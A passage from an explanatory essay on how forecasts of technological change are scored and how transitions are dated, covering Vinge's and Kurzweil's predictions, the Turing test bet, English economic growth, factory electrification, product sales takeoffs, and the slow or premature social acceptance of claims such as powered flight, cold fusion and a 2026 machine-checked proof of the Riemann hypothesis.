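The forecast was also conditional. According to its subtitle, population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it has for two millennia, and the article ends by calling for a birth rate about half as high. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, so one could defend the article as a warning about a condition that no longer holds. The forecast may not have been entirely serious either. MacEachern points out in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster had trained as a magician, defended the article without ever admitting to a joke, and never wrote about human population again. These defences concern what he intended, but extending the curve was still a bad way to predict what would happen in 2026,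 even though the curve had fitted two thousand years of data and then about thirty years of new data.

### Vinge's range of dates

In the abstract of his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He also wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, kept to those two years in notes for a talk to AI researchers, and still considered the singularity the most likely outcome, barring a catastrophe.

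Vinge was right about the early end of the range, since no superhuman intelligence had appeared by 2005. The thirty years in his abstract ended in 2023, when no machine surpassed people "in every intellectual and creative dimension", the standard he set in 2010. The claim therefore failed as a forecast of superhuman AI, but he had predicted only the *means* to create it. If someone builds a superhuman machine within a few years, using methods that researchers already had in 2023, a defender could argue that he was right, though nobody could have checked this in 2023.

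The late end of the range remains open until the end of 2030. Even if the singularity has not arrived by then, the prediction will be hard to score, because "surprised" doesn't specify a probability. A miss would count much more against a forecaster who had been 95% sure than against one who had been 70% sure. Vinge died in 2024, so he can no longer clarify which figure was closer to his view.

People may also disagree about whether the singularity has arrived, since each additional route to it gives defenders of a prediction another way to claim success. By 2010 Vinge's list of possible routes also included sensors and processors spread throughout the environment, and he thought people and the cloud together were already producing radical intellectual change.

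Part of Vinge's evidence that his prediction was on schedule was that computers had reached petaflop speeds, a thousand trillion calculations per second, and seemed to be on the path that the roboticist Hans Moravec had projected. The hardware was arriving on time, but it was only one ingredient of the superhuman mind Vinge had predicted.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil left the longest record to check. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019 and later years in detail. In early 2010 he scored 108 of his predictions for 2009 himself, and IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), by the science journalist John Rennie, gives the breakdown. Kurzweil counted 89 as entirely correct and 13 as "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years, for a total of 102 out of 108, or 94%. He called three others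 partially correct, two about ten years off and one wrong.

His admirers more often quote an accuracy of 86%. It comes from a longer list of 147 predictions, of which he counted 115 as correct and 12 as essentially correct. If the late ones don't count as correct, his own scores fall to 82% on the shorter list and 78% on the longer one.

Outside assessors gave Kurzweil far lower scores. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group did the same through Youtopia, a website that awarded points for volunteer work. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for the predictions about 2019, with 105 statements and 34 assessors, who made 3,078 judgments. He told them to judge the predictions against the world as it was in 2019 and to ignore the pandemic that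 followed.

| Scored by | Year predicted | Statements | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, shorter list | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 6% |
| Kurzweil, longer list | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 14% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | about 24% | about 65% |

In Kurzweil's own rows, the true column includes predictions he called essentially correct, and the false column contains everything else. The other rows do not add up to 100% because the volunteers could not decide about the remaining statements.

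More than half of the judgments on the 2019 predictions were "false", the harshest rating available. The 34 assessors were unanimous on five statements and rated all five false. Accuracy seems to have fallen as the forecasts reached further ahead, though the comparison is rough because different people judged the two sets.

### Which kinds of prediction did best

Kurzweil did better on software than on most other subjects. A commenter on Armstrong's assessment went through the 2019 list and picked out speech recognition, machine translation in ordinary conversation and glasses with live captions as successes. All three had become possible only in the previous few years. Kurzweil had also expected neural networks, the kind of program behind most of today's AI, to be in wide use by 2019. The methods in use in 1999 gave little reason to expect any of this. The commenter also thought Kurzweil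 had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change. This is one person's impression rather than a count, but the individual cases support it.

Kurzweil expected computer chips to be made of carbon nanotubes by 2019, but chip makers were still using silicon that year. He also claimed that three-dimensional chips were already common in 2009. IEEE Spectrum pointed out that a 2008 market survey projected that even by 2015 they would make up only about a quarter of the memory market and 6% of the rest. His forecasts of computing speed held up better than those of what computers would look like. He expected people in 2009 to wear at least a dozen networked computers, some in rings and earrings.

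Kurzweil's prediction about medicine was less accurate. In his 2001 essay, he expected that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year, so the average person's remaining years would no longer shrink with age. World life expectancy was then rising by about 0.3 years per year, and it did not speed up as he expected. By 2016 he had moved the milestone to 2029, a delay of more than a year for each year that had passed.

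Some of Kurzweil's clearest failures were predictions about virtual reality, including several that all 34 assessors rejected. Virtual reality headsets existed in 2019, but few people spent much time in them. Many of his predictions depended on whether people would want to use a device every day, which is a different thing to predict from whether the device will exist.

Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely. Both predictions were false in 2019, and both became true for a time during the pandemic in 2020. The technology had been ready for years, but people used it on that scale only when they had to. Someone who scored the predictions in the spring of 2020 could have called them one year late, even though they had come true because of the pandemic.

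One of Kurzweil's best-known successful predictions was about chess. In the 1980s he expected a computer to beat the world champion in 1998, and Deep Blue did it in 1997. Chess has a rating scale and a clear result, and the prediction could come true without people adopting a new technology.

### Why the scores disagree

Kurzweil and his assessors disagree partly because his predictions were vaguely worded. In 2005 he told an audience that computers would "disappear" by 2010, becoming small enough to be embedded in clothing and surroundings. This could be called correct because smartphones became popular. Rennie replied that smartphones were already on sale when Kurzweil spoke, so on that reading he had predicted very little. Kurzweil had also written that translation software would be "commonly used" in telephone calls by 2009. He defended this by pointing to phone apps released at the end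 of that year.

But vagueness cannot account for most of the difference. The nine volunteers could not decide about roughly 12% of the statements. Counting all of those as correct would raise Kurzweil's score from 42% to 54%, still 40 points below his own figure.

Predictions are also hard to count because many depend on one another. If three predictions depend on a fourth that proves false, an assessor may record four failures where Kurzweil records one. Successes can be overcounted too. Separate predictions about laptops, supercomputers and software speed may all follow from Moore's law, so a forecaster who is right about the law gets several points. Kurzweil also predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel, and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One assessor marked the first claim false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks for a forecast that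 had failed.

Even so, dependence would have to be extreme to explain the gap. By the nine volunteers' figures, roughly 79 of 172 statements were false, while Kurzweil counted all but six of the predictions on his own list as correct. Each of those six would have to contain about 13 of the volunteers' false statements on average.

The assessors came mainly from online communities interested in forecasting, and commenters suggested that such people would read Kurzweil less charitably than he read himself. Some assessors may also have known too little about new products, while Kurzweil may have assumed that the latest technology was more widespread than it was. The two groups of volunteers differed by 12 points on the same predictions, which gives some idea of how much the choice of assessor matters. The gap between Kurzweil and the kinder group was 52 points, so his own score is not credible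 even if the assessors were somewhat harsh.

The low scores do not prove that Kurzweil was a bad forecaster. Armstrong considered even 30% far better than chance, since many statements were specific, and called him an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. But nobody knows what score chance would produce on such a list. Random guesses would nearly always be wrong, while a cautious person could get nearly everything right by predicting little change. A fair comparison would need other people's judgments of the same statements, made in 1999. Rennie's Internet example shows why this matters. Kurzweil predicted in 1990 that portable computers would connect people to international networks, but in 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up telephone numbers and chat with strangers.

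### Late or wrong

Kurzweil's defenders often say that he is right about the technology but gets the date wrong. One of them thought it unfair to call his solar power forecast a failure. Kurzweil expected solar power to reach a tipping point around 2010, and it became as cheap as grid electricity in Spain in 2012. Two years is a small error for a forecast made many years ahead.

It is hard to decide how late a prediction can come true and still count as a success. Most of Kurzweil's predictions describe technologies that people would probably keep once they had them, so his score should rise with time whether or not his method is good. The defence would be easier to test if it specified the delay. If he is always ten years too early, most of his predictions for 2019 should be true in 2029. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, they should be true in 2039, forty years after he wrote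 them. Some readers have suggested that his 2009 predictions had mostly come true by 2019, but Armstrong has not had assessors check this.

A constant delay of ten years would move Kurzweil's date for the singularity from 2045 to 2055, while progress at half the speed he expected, counted from his 2005 book, would move it to 2085.

Lateness also matters when a prediction gives a date. Kurzweil says he began studying technological trends because businesses often fail through bad timing, even when they build what they set out to build. By that standard, his dates for self-driving cars and live speech translation were too early for a company to rely on.

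### The 2029 bet and the 2045 date

Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, agreed in advance on rules for judging one of Kurzweil's predictions, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a machine tries to convince human judges, through written conversation, that it is a person. Kapor bet that no computer would pass by then. The stake is $20,000, according to IEEE Spectrum.

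They agreed on the rules in 2002. Each of three judges talks for two hours with the computer and for two hours with each of three people. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. It must also rank at least as high as two of the three people when the judges rank all four by how human they seem.

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that an AI system had passed a shorter version of the Turing test. Each participant exchanged written messages with a person and a machine at the same time, and had five minutes to decide which was which. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time. Random guessing would have produced 50%, so participants found the machine more convincing than the real people. Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same instruction,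 scored 56%. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23%.

This counts in Kurzweil's favour, since many people had thought that passing even a short test was far off, but it doesn't win him the bet. A judge in the bet has 24 times as long with each candidate, and can return to earlier answers, teach the candidate something new or look for inconsistencies. GPT-4.5 also did much worse without the persona. The experiment measured how well a system could pass for a person in a brief chat, whereas Kurzweil wanted the test to show human-level intelligence.

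According to IEEE Spectrum, he also expected researchers to get machines to that level by first reverse-engineering the human brain. The systems that passed the 2025 test learned mainly from enormous amounts of text. Even if human-level AI arrives by 2029, as he predicted, he will have been at least partly wrong about how it would happen.

The 2045 date is harder to assess. Kurzweil still stood by both dates in 2024, but his record supports the earlier one more. The 2029 prediction is mainly about software, where he has done relatively well. The merger with machines that he expects by 2045 would require major advances in medicine and in devices that connect to the brain, and people would have to want them. His earlier predictions failed most often in similar areas.

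### Do predictors expect AI within their own lifetimes?

Many people suspect that forecasters tend to predict a breakthrough they hope for will arrive just before the end of their own lives. Kevin Kelly called this the Maes-Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. If so, a 30-year-old should expect AI in about fifty years and a 60-year-old in about twenty.

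In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala used 95 dated predictions of human-level AI to test whether people tend to predict that it will arrive just before they die. They compared each predicted date with the predictor's life expectancy and found no such cluster. Young and old predictors tended to give similar waiting times. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, and the share was similar for experts and non-experts. The predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern.

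The result is evidence against one bias among forecasters but suggests a different problem. If people in both 1970 and 2010 thought that AI was about twenty years away, their answers could not have depended much on how far the technology had advanced. Twenty years may be a convenient prediction because it is soon enough to interest an audience but too far off for anyone to check soon.

Vinge and Kurzweil at least did not postpone their dates as time passed. Vinge gave the same range in 2010 as in 1993, and Kurzweil has kept 2029 as his date for human-level AI since 1999. Their forecasts will therefore become easier to judge over the next few years.

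## When did earlier technological transitions happen?

To score a forecast, one has to know when the predicted event happened, and that can be hard to settle even centuries later. Economic historians have placed the start of sustained growth in England as early as 1270 and as late as the 1780s. Electric power went on sale in 1882, but American factories gained little productivity from it until the 1920s. People who date a transition differently often agree about most of the facts, but they measure different things or require different amounts of change before they call it a transition.

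### The Industrial Revolution as a take-off

In 1960 the economist Walt Rostow described industrialisation as a "take-off" and said Britain's happened between 1783 and 1802. The national accounts that Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published two years later seemed to fit his dates. By their figures, output per person hardly grew between 1760 and 1780, then grew by 1.08% a year until 1801 and by 1.61% a year until 1831.

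The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised these estimates sharply downward in the 1980s. Crafts put growth per person at 0.35% a year for 1780–1801 and 0.52% for 1801–1831. At the newer rate, the average person's output would have risen by 17% in the thirty years after 1801, compared with 61% at the older rate. Harley later wrote in a review of Deane and Cole's *British Economic Growth, 1688-1959* that other researchers had superseded many of its estimates, largely in work that the book had prompted.

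Part of the problem was combining industries that grew at very different speeds. Cotton output rose by about 2,200% between 1770 and 1815, while most industries other than cotton and iron grew by 40 to 200%. An older index of industrial output was based on the assumption that industries without records had grown as fast as the average of the others, which doubled cotton's effective weight from 6% to 12%. In a simplified example where every other industry doubles its output, total industrial output reaches 3.3 times its original level if cotton starts at 6% of the total, and 4.5 times if it starts at 12%. Giving cotton too much weight could therefore make the whole economy appear to take off.

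Crafts later found, from new evidence about people's occupations, that industry was already much larger in the mid-eighteenth century than he and others had assumed in the 1980s. Fewer workers must therefore have moved into industry afterwards, so output per industrial worker must have grown faster than they had thought. It still grew more slowly than the older writers had claimed, and Crafts considered the main revision "basically intact".

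The lower growth rates also moved the starting date earlier. Historians work backwards from the nineteenth century, when the records are better, so slower growth after 1780 means Britain was already richer in 1780 than Deane and Cole had thought. Some of the growth must have happened before 1780.

### Inferring productivity from wages and population

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, looked for that earlier growth in England between 1250 and 1870. They wanted to date the start of productivity growth, meaning growth in what people could produce from given amounts of land, labour and capital. Nobody recorded productivity in 1250, but wages and population are among the best-documented economic facts of the period. Their simplest model connects the two:

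W = (1 − α)·A·(Z/L)^α

W is the real wage, A is productivity, Z is the amount of land, which is fixed, and L is the number of workers. When more people share the same land, each additional worker produces less and wages fall. The constant α says how steeply. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

log A = log W + α·log L + constant

so anyone who knows wages, population and α can calculate how productivity changed.

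Bouscasse and his colleagues estimated α from the Black Death of 1348 because it killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to wages. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a law of 1351 had tried to hold wages at their old level. This gave an α of 0.70. With that value, losing 32% of the population raises wages by about 31% even if productivity stays the same. If the population doubles and wages do not fall, productivity must have risen by 62%.

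Wages in England rose enormously after the plagues, then fell as the population recovered. By 1630 both wages and population were almost exactly the same as in 1300, which suggests little or no lasting gain in productivity over those three centuries. After that, population and wages began to rise together. In the model, this can happen only if productivity is growing.

To date the change, the three economists allowed for one break in the growth rate at any time between 1550 and 1800, and calculated the probability that it fell in each decade. The most likely decade was the one beginning in 1600. They put the probability of a break before 1640 at 60%, and before 1680 at 73%, so the headline date of 1600 is less certain than it looks. They also included a break in 1810, but they chose that date in advance because of the Industrial Revolution rather than estimating it.

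The size of the acceleration after 1810 depends heavily on what the model contains. The table gives productivity growth per decade.

| Model | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1810 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| Adds capital and population dynamics | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Also lets the importance of land fall after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

Before steam power, land limited the energy supply, because most energy came from firewood or from food for workers and animals. Coal removed that limit. In the last model, which the economists prefer, the weight of land in production falls from 0.54 before the Industrial Revolution to 0.29 in 1860. Wages then fall less as the population grows, so the model needs less productivity growth to explain the observed wages. The break around 1810 therefore looks dramatic if the switch to coal is counted as an improvement in productivity,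 and modest if it is counted separately.

The estimated growth rates also changed between versions of the paper, though every version has growth starting in 1600. Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) reproduces the first abstract, which gave growth of 4% per decade between 1600 and 1810. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2023) gave 3% per decade until 1760 and 6% from 1770. The published article, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), gives 2% per decade after 1600. The starting date hardly changed when the economists tried other wage series and allowed for a possible rise in the number of days people worked per year.

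Output per person gives a later date than productivity. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, analysed annual estimates of output per person from 1270 to 1913. They found no trend growth until the 1660s, followed by two accelerations, one before the Industrial Revolution and one after it. Both studies could be right despite the sixty-year gap. In the wage model, productivity growth led to population growth, which held down the gains per person, so income could well have started to rise later than productivity.

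### What people could have seen at the time

Nobody living in England in 1600 could have noticed that growth had begun. At 2% per decade, productivity rises by about 13% in sixty years and takes 350 years to double. Detecting growth this slow took modern statistics and several centuries of data, including population figures that historians reconstructed only in the twentieth century.

Wages were easier to observe, but they were misleading. Real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 although productivity was rising, so a building labourer who judged by his own pay would have concluded that nothing was improving. Friedrich Engels, writing in 1845, blamed employers for keeping the gains. Bouscasse and his colleagues think wages stagnated because rapid population growth pushed them down about as fast as productivity pushed them up.

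Other changes were easy to see. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670. England had six million people in 1740 and almost twenty million in 1860. Its total energy consumption rose more than tenfold between 1700 and 1850, and coal supplied nearly all of the increase. A merchant who tracked coal shipments would have had a much better indicator than the labourer. But he could not have known whether the growth would last, and a large increase in coal use did not prove that people were getting better off.

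### Electricity and the redesign of factories

Thomas Edison's companies opened central power stations in London and New York in 1882, three years after he developed his light bulb. The economist Paul David used electricity to show how slowly a major invention can spread. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, published by Faster, Please!, cites his figures for the turn of the century, when only 3% of homes had electric light and electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories.

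In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) tried to explain why a wave of inventions in microelectronics and communications had coincided with disappointing productivity growth. He argued that a similar delay had followed the invention of electric power, because factories had to be redesigned before they could benefit much from it.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. The shafts were heavy and needed strong walls to support them. Machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them, even if that didn't suit the order of the work. When owners first bought electric motors, they mostly kept this arrangement. Each motor turned a section of shaft that drove a group of machines, a system known as group drive. Buteau's *New Technologies Take Time to Reach the Productivity Stats* summarises David as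 arguing that swapping one source of power for another in this way brought almost no measurable gain.

The larger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains how they arose. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with the machines arranged in the order of the work, so materials moved through it faster and with less backtracking. Managers could also shut down or rearrange one department without stopping the rest.

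Factory owners were slow to switch to electricity because their old plants still worked and were not worth scrapping. Electricity from the public supply also remained fairly expensive until 1914–17, when its price fell substantially in real terms. In the 1920s, conditions favoured investment, and companies built new, all-electric plants. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929.

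Productivity in American manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1% a year. David and Wright checked whether the recovery from the First World War could have caused this jump. They had no annual figures for overall productivity, so they used output per worker, whose trend growth was 1.5% a year in 1899–1914 and 5.1% in 1919–1929. The earlier period ends before American industry was fully at war, so wartime disruption cannot have lowered its growth rate.

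Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which suggested a common cause rather than a few unusual industries. Factories also got more output from each dollar of buildings and equipment, as one would expect if electricity made expensive shafts and heavy walls unnecessary. The ratio of capital to output fell in 15 of 17 industry groups during the 1920s, after rising in all 17 between 1899 and 1909. It tended to fall most where electrification had gone furthest.

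The labour market also changed. Mass immigration from Europe had brought in more than a million people a year before 1914, but the war interrupted it and new laws then ended it. Industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade before. Employers became more selective about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of electrification and these changes.

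Others doubt that electricity deserves so much credit. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023) quotes the economist Richard Langlois, who points out that productivity growth in the 1920s was spread across the economy. He attributes it mainly to America's tolerance of creative destruction, in which new firms and methods displace old ones. David and Wright cite the same breadth as evidence for their own explanation, so it does not decide between the two. The link between electrification and the falling capital ratio is more specific and counts in their favour. But Ristuccia and Solomou, in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compared the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and found no general boost to productivity from the spread of electric power. Electrification may have been necessary for the productivity gains in American factories, but it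 was not enough by itself.

### When sales of a new product take off

Marketing researchers have many product launches to compare, so they can test a rule for dating a transition. Golder and Tellis (1997), in *Will It Ever Fly?*, studied how new kinds of household goods sold after launch. Sales typically stayed low for years and then jumped, by more than 400% on average. Textbooks showed the growth as a smooth curve, and the managers Golder and Tellis spoke to had little idea that such jumps were normal.

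Golder and Tellis had to decide how large a jump in sales counts as a takeoff. Sales that rise from 1,000 to 3,000 units have tripled, but a few shops placing trial orders could account for that. A product that already sells a million units a year may need a much smaller percentage increase. They therefore drew a single curve for all products, showing the percentage growth required at each starting level of sales. The required percentage falls as the starting level rises. The takeoff is the first year in which a product's growth exceeds the curve.

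The lecture notes *Take-off Disruption* list three samples, of 11, 10 and 10 product categories. The rule identified the takeoff correctly in more than 90% of the categories. This shows that a fixed rule can find the bend that people see in the finished sales curve. The test is less demanding than it sounds, because a takeoff is only a feature of the sales figures. There is no independent event to check the rule against, such as the start of a chain reaction in a reactor.

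Sixteen products launched after the Second World War took an average of six years to take off, compared with 18 years for products launched before the war. When the postwar products took off, their price had fallen to 63% of its original level, and only 1.7% of households had bought one. Many products took off when their price came close to $1,000, $500 or $100.

Golder and Tellis also tried to predict when a product would take off. They used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a product takes off in a particular year if it has not already done so. It starts from a baseline chance for each year after launch and multiplies it by a factor that depends on the product's price, the share of households that own it, and its launch year. Predictions made at launch were off by 1.9 years on average, and those made a year before takeoff were off by 1.2 years.

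A low price does not necessarily cause a takeoff, since higher sales also allow manufacturers to cut prices. Golder and Tellis acknowledged that their method could not separate the two effects. *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* (Agarwal and Bayus, 2002) offers another explanation. Few people want the first versions of a new product because they are primitive. As more companies enter the market, the product improves, and sales take off whether or not it also becomes much cheaper.

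A technology can pass the takeoff rule's test without any change in its growth rate. Suppose the rule required growth of 400% at sales of 10,000 units but only 50% at a million. A product whose sales grew by 60% every year would fail the test when it was small and pass it later. The rule would then place a "knee" in an exponential curve, which has none. This is mostly not a problem for household goods, because their growth rates do jump. For anything else, one would have to check separately whether the growth rate had changed.

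### Five criteria for a dated transition

The three cases suggest that a claim about the date of a transition needs a named quantity, a baseline, a minimum size of change, evidence that the change persisted, and a mechanism. None of the cases meets all five requirements perfectly.

| Criterion | Growth in England | Electricity in US factories | Sales of a new product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named quantity | Productivity, inferred from wages and population | Productivity in manufacturing | Annual sales in one product category |
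| Baseline | No growth from 1250 to 1600 | Under 1% a year for about thirty years | Sales before the jump |
| Size of change | 2% per decade | More than 5% a year | More growth than the curve requires at that level of sales |
| Persistence | More than two centuries | The 1920s, and by David and Wright's account the start of fast growth that lasted into the 1970s | The rule does not require it |
| Mechanism | Disputed | Redesigned factories and a changed labour market | Lower prices, better products or both |

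People who agree about what happened can still disagree about when a transition occurred if they mean different changes. "The electrical age" began in 1882 if it means that customers could buy power from a central station, and around 1919 if it means that electricity drove half of American factory machinery.

A poorly chosen baseline can lead researchers to miss a transition or to see one that didn't happen. Transportation equipment was the only industry group whose productivity growth did not speed up in the 1920s. Its productivity grew quickly in that decade, but it had grown exceptionally quickly in the one before, when Ford introduced the moving assembly line. Measured from 1909, the same industry would be a leader in productivity growth. Errors in the data can mislead in a similar way. A well-known series of English productivity by the economic historian Gregory Clark contained a mistake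 that produced a false drop of about 22% between the 1540s and the 1550s, so anyone measuring from the 1550s would have seen a recovery that never happened.

How large a change must be to count as a transition matters most when growth is slow. The economist Michael Kremer used estimates of world population to argue that growth had been positive for many thousands of years. His figures imply that productivity rose by about 0.4% per decade between 1200 and 1500. That rate is too small to distinguish from zero in the English data, so "growth began in 1600" means that growth became large enough to detect then. Anyone who counts any growth at all would have to give a much earlier date, and could not find that date from English wages.

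It takes time to establish that a change will persist, and sometimes even a long wait is not enough. English real wages rose by 161% between 1270 and 1440. An observer in 1440 would have had a named quantity, a baseline, a huge change and more than a century of improvement, yet by 1600 most of the gain had gone. The best clue that the gain might not last was its cause. Wages had risen because plague had killed so many workers, and that effect would weaken as the population recovered. By contrast, a factory owner who had rebuilt his plant around electric motors had no reason to go back to shafts and belts.

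Dating a transition can also help rule out a possible cause. According to one influential theory, English growth began because the Glorious Revolution of 1688 limited the power of the Crown and made property more secure. Bouscasse and his colleagues argue that growth started almost a century too early for that, and suggest printing, literacy, the Reformation or the expansion of trade as possible causes instead. Their argument is less certain than their date suggests, because they put the probability that growth began before 1680 at 73%. That leaves a 27% chance that it began later, in which case the theory could still be right.

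## Why are transitions often recognised late?

Nobody in 1600 could have known that English growth had begun, because the evidence did not yet exist. People can also recognise a transition late when the evidence exists, because most of them cannot inspect it and wait to see what others conclude. Social proof is belief that something has happened because other people, experts or institutions accept it. Almost everyone depends on it for most of what they know about technology.

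### What acceptance by others is worth

An endorsement is evidence for a claim only to the extent that it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and an expert who examines it is four times as likely to endorse it if it is true as if it is false. One endorsement raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. If three experts check the claim independently and all endorse it, the odds rise to 64:9, or 88%. If two of them endorse it only because they trust the first, the probability stays at 31%, and newspaper reports that three experts agree don't raise it.

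Expert agreement tends to follow the event by months or years, because checking takes time and an expert who endorses a false claim usually loses more than one who waits. Press coverage can be faster, but often it shows only that an editor found the claim interesting and its source respectable. Prizes and official declarations are slower because they are hard to take back. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and the Clay Mathematics Institute awarded him its $1 million prize for the problem in 2010. Mathematicians had long accepted the proof by then, but the award gave people who knew no topology a reason to accept it too.

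### The Wright brothers, 1903 to 1908

Wilbur and Orville Wright first flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903, but most of the world did not believe them until August 1908. The evidence reached different people at different times.

| Date | Event | Who had good evidence by then |
|---|---|---|
| December 1903 | Four flights near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, the longest lasting 59 seconds | The brothers and five local witnesses |
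| September 1904 | First full circle, near Dayton, Ohio | Amos Root, who described it in his beekeeping magazine the following January |
| October 1905 | A flight of 24 miles in 39 minutes | Neighbours and some Dayton residents |
| April 1906 | *Scientific American* publishes confirmation from witnesses | Readers who followed aviation |
| August 1908 | Wilbur flies near Le Mans, France | French aviators, and soon newspaper readers everywhere |

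Newspapers both overstated and overlooked the Wright brothers' progress. The day after the first flights, a Virginia paper reported that the machine had flown three miles. In May 1904 the brothers invited reporters to Dayton, but calm air and engine trouble kept the aeroplane from flying properly, and the reporters lost interest. After October 1905 the Wrights did not fly for two and a half years because they wanted to sell the machine before rivals could copy it.

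The doubters therefore had some excuse. In January 1906 *Scientific American* took the lack of press reports as evidence that the Wright brothers had not made the long flights they claimed, arguing that America's reporters would surely have found out. The magazine then wrote to reported witnesses, some of whom it could have asked in 1904, and their replies changed its position within three months.

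Wilbur Wright's first flight at Le Mans lasted less than two minutes, far shorter than the flight of 1905. It persuaded people because experts who had publicly doubted him were watching, and several of them apologised. The Smithsonian Institution, whose former head had built a rival machine, withheld full credit until 1942, so dating powered flight by official recognition would put it 39 years late.

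### An institution that waits on purpose

In the United States, a committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research decides when recessions began and ended. It defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee has to wait to see whether a decline lasts, and government agencies keep revising the figures, so it doesn't announce a date until it is unlikely to have to change it.

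| Economy peaked | Committee announced the peak | Recession ended |
|---|---|---|
| July 1990 | April 1991 | March 1991 |
| March 2001 | November 2001 | November 2001 |
| December 2007 | December 2008 | June 2009 |
| February 2020 | June 2020 | April 2020 |

In three of these four cases, the recession was over or in its last month when the committee announced that it had begun. The 2008 decision was difficult because the official figures then showed output growing in the first half of that year. The committee relied heavily on employment, which had peaked in December 2007 and had declined since. Later revisions showed that output had fallen in the first quarter of 2008.

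This delay does little harm because people who have to respond to a recession act on faster, less reliable evidence. Congress, for example, passed tax rebates to support the economy in February 2008, ten months before the committee's announcement. The committee's date is useful to people who study recessions.

### Early acclaim for cold fusion

Social proof can also arrive too soon. On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had used a palladium electrode to pass a current through heavy water, which contains a heavy form of hydrogen called deuterium. They said the cell gave off more heat than chemistry could explain. Within three weeks, Utah's legislature had voted $5 million for research, two other universities had reported partial confirmations, and thousands of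 chemists had applauded Pons at a meeting in Dallas.

Fleischmann and Pons had reported far too few neutrons for the known fusion of deuterium to explain their heat. That reaction releases nearly a trillion neutrons a second for each watt of heat, enough to kill a person nearby within hours, but their figure was only tens of thousands a second. Georgia Tech soon withdrew its confirmation because its neutron detector had been reacting to heat. On 1 May researchers from the California Institute of Technology told a meeting of physicists that they had found neither the extra heat nor the neutrons.

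The favourable results came first partly because they were quicker to announce. A laboratory that saw an effect could call a press conference, while one that saw nothing had to rule out a mistake in its own experiment before saying so. Counting confirmations in mid-April therefore overstated the evidence. It was more useful to ask whether anyone had run a test that would have failed if the claim were false, and had published enough detail for others to repeat it.

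### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 mathematicians had to judge a much more surprising claim, and they could test it within hours. Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, and says that if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Reputation had been a poor guide to earlier claims of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. When Michael Atiyah presented one in 2018, people took notice because of his standing as a mathematician, but Gizmodo's *Mathematicians Skeptical of Supposed Million-Dollar Proof* quotes a specialist who found it "incorrect, or at best far from complete". In *Kumar Eswaran's proof of RH*, a discussion started by Fabricius (2021), mathematicians considered another claim, which an Indian expert committee had endorsed after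 a year-long review. One replied that the error in the proof had been well known for years.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released his proof on 20 November 2026. He had found it with an unreleased version of the company's AI model, Claude. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, but no full proof that a person could read. As late as August, after Claude made progress on a related question, Scientific American had described the problem as no closer to being solved.

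Lean can show that an argument proves the theorem written in a file, but not that this theorem is the famous problem. Eight days before the release, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, had explained how to test AI-written proofs. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced that the proof met all four of its criteria:

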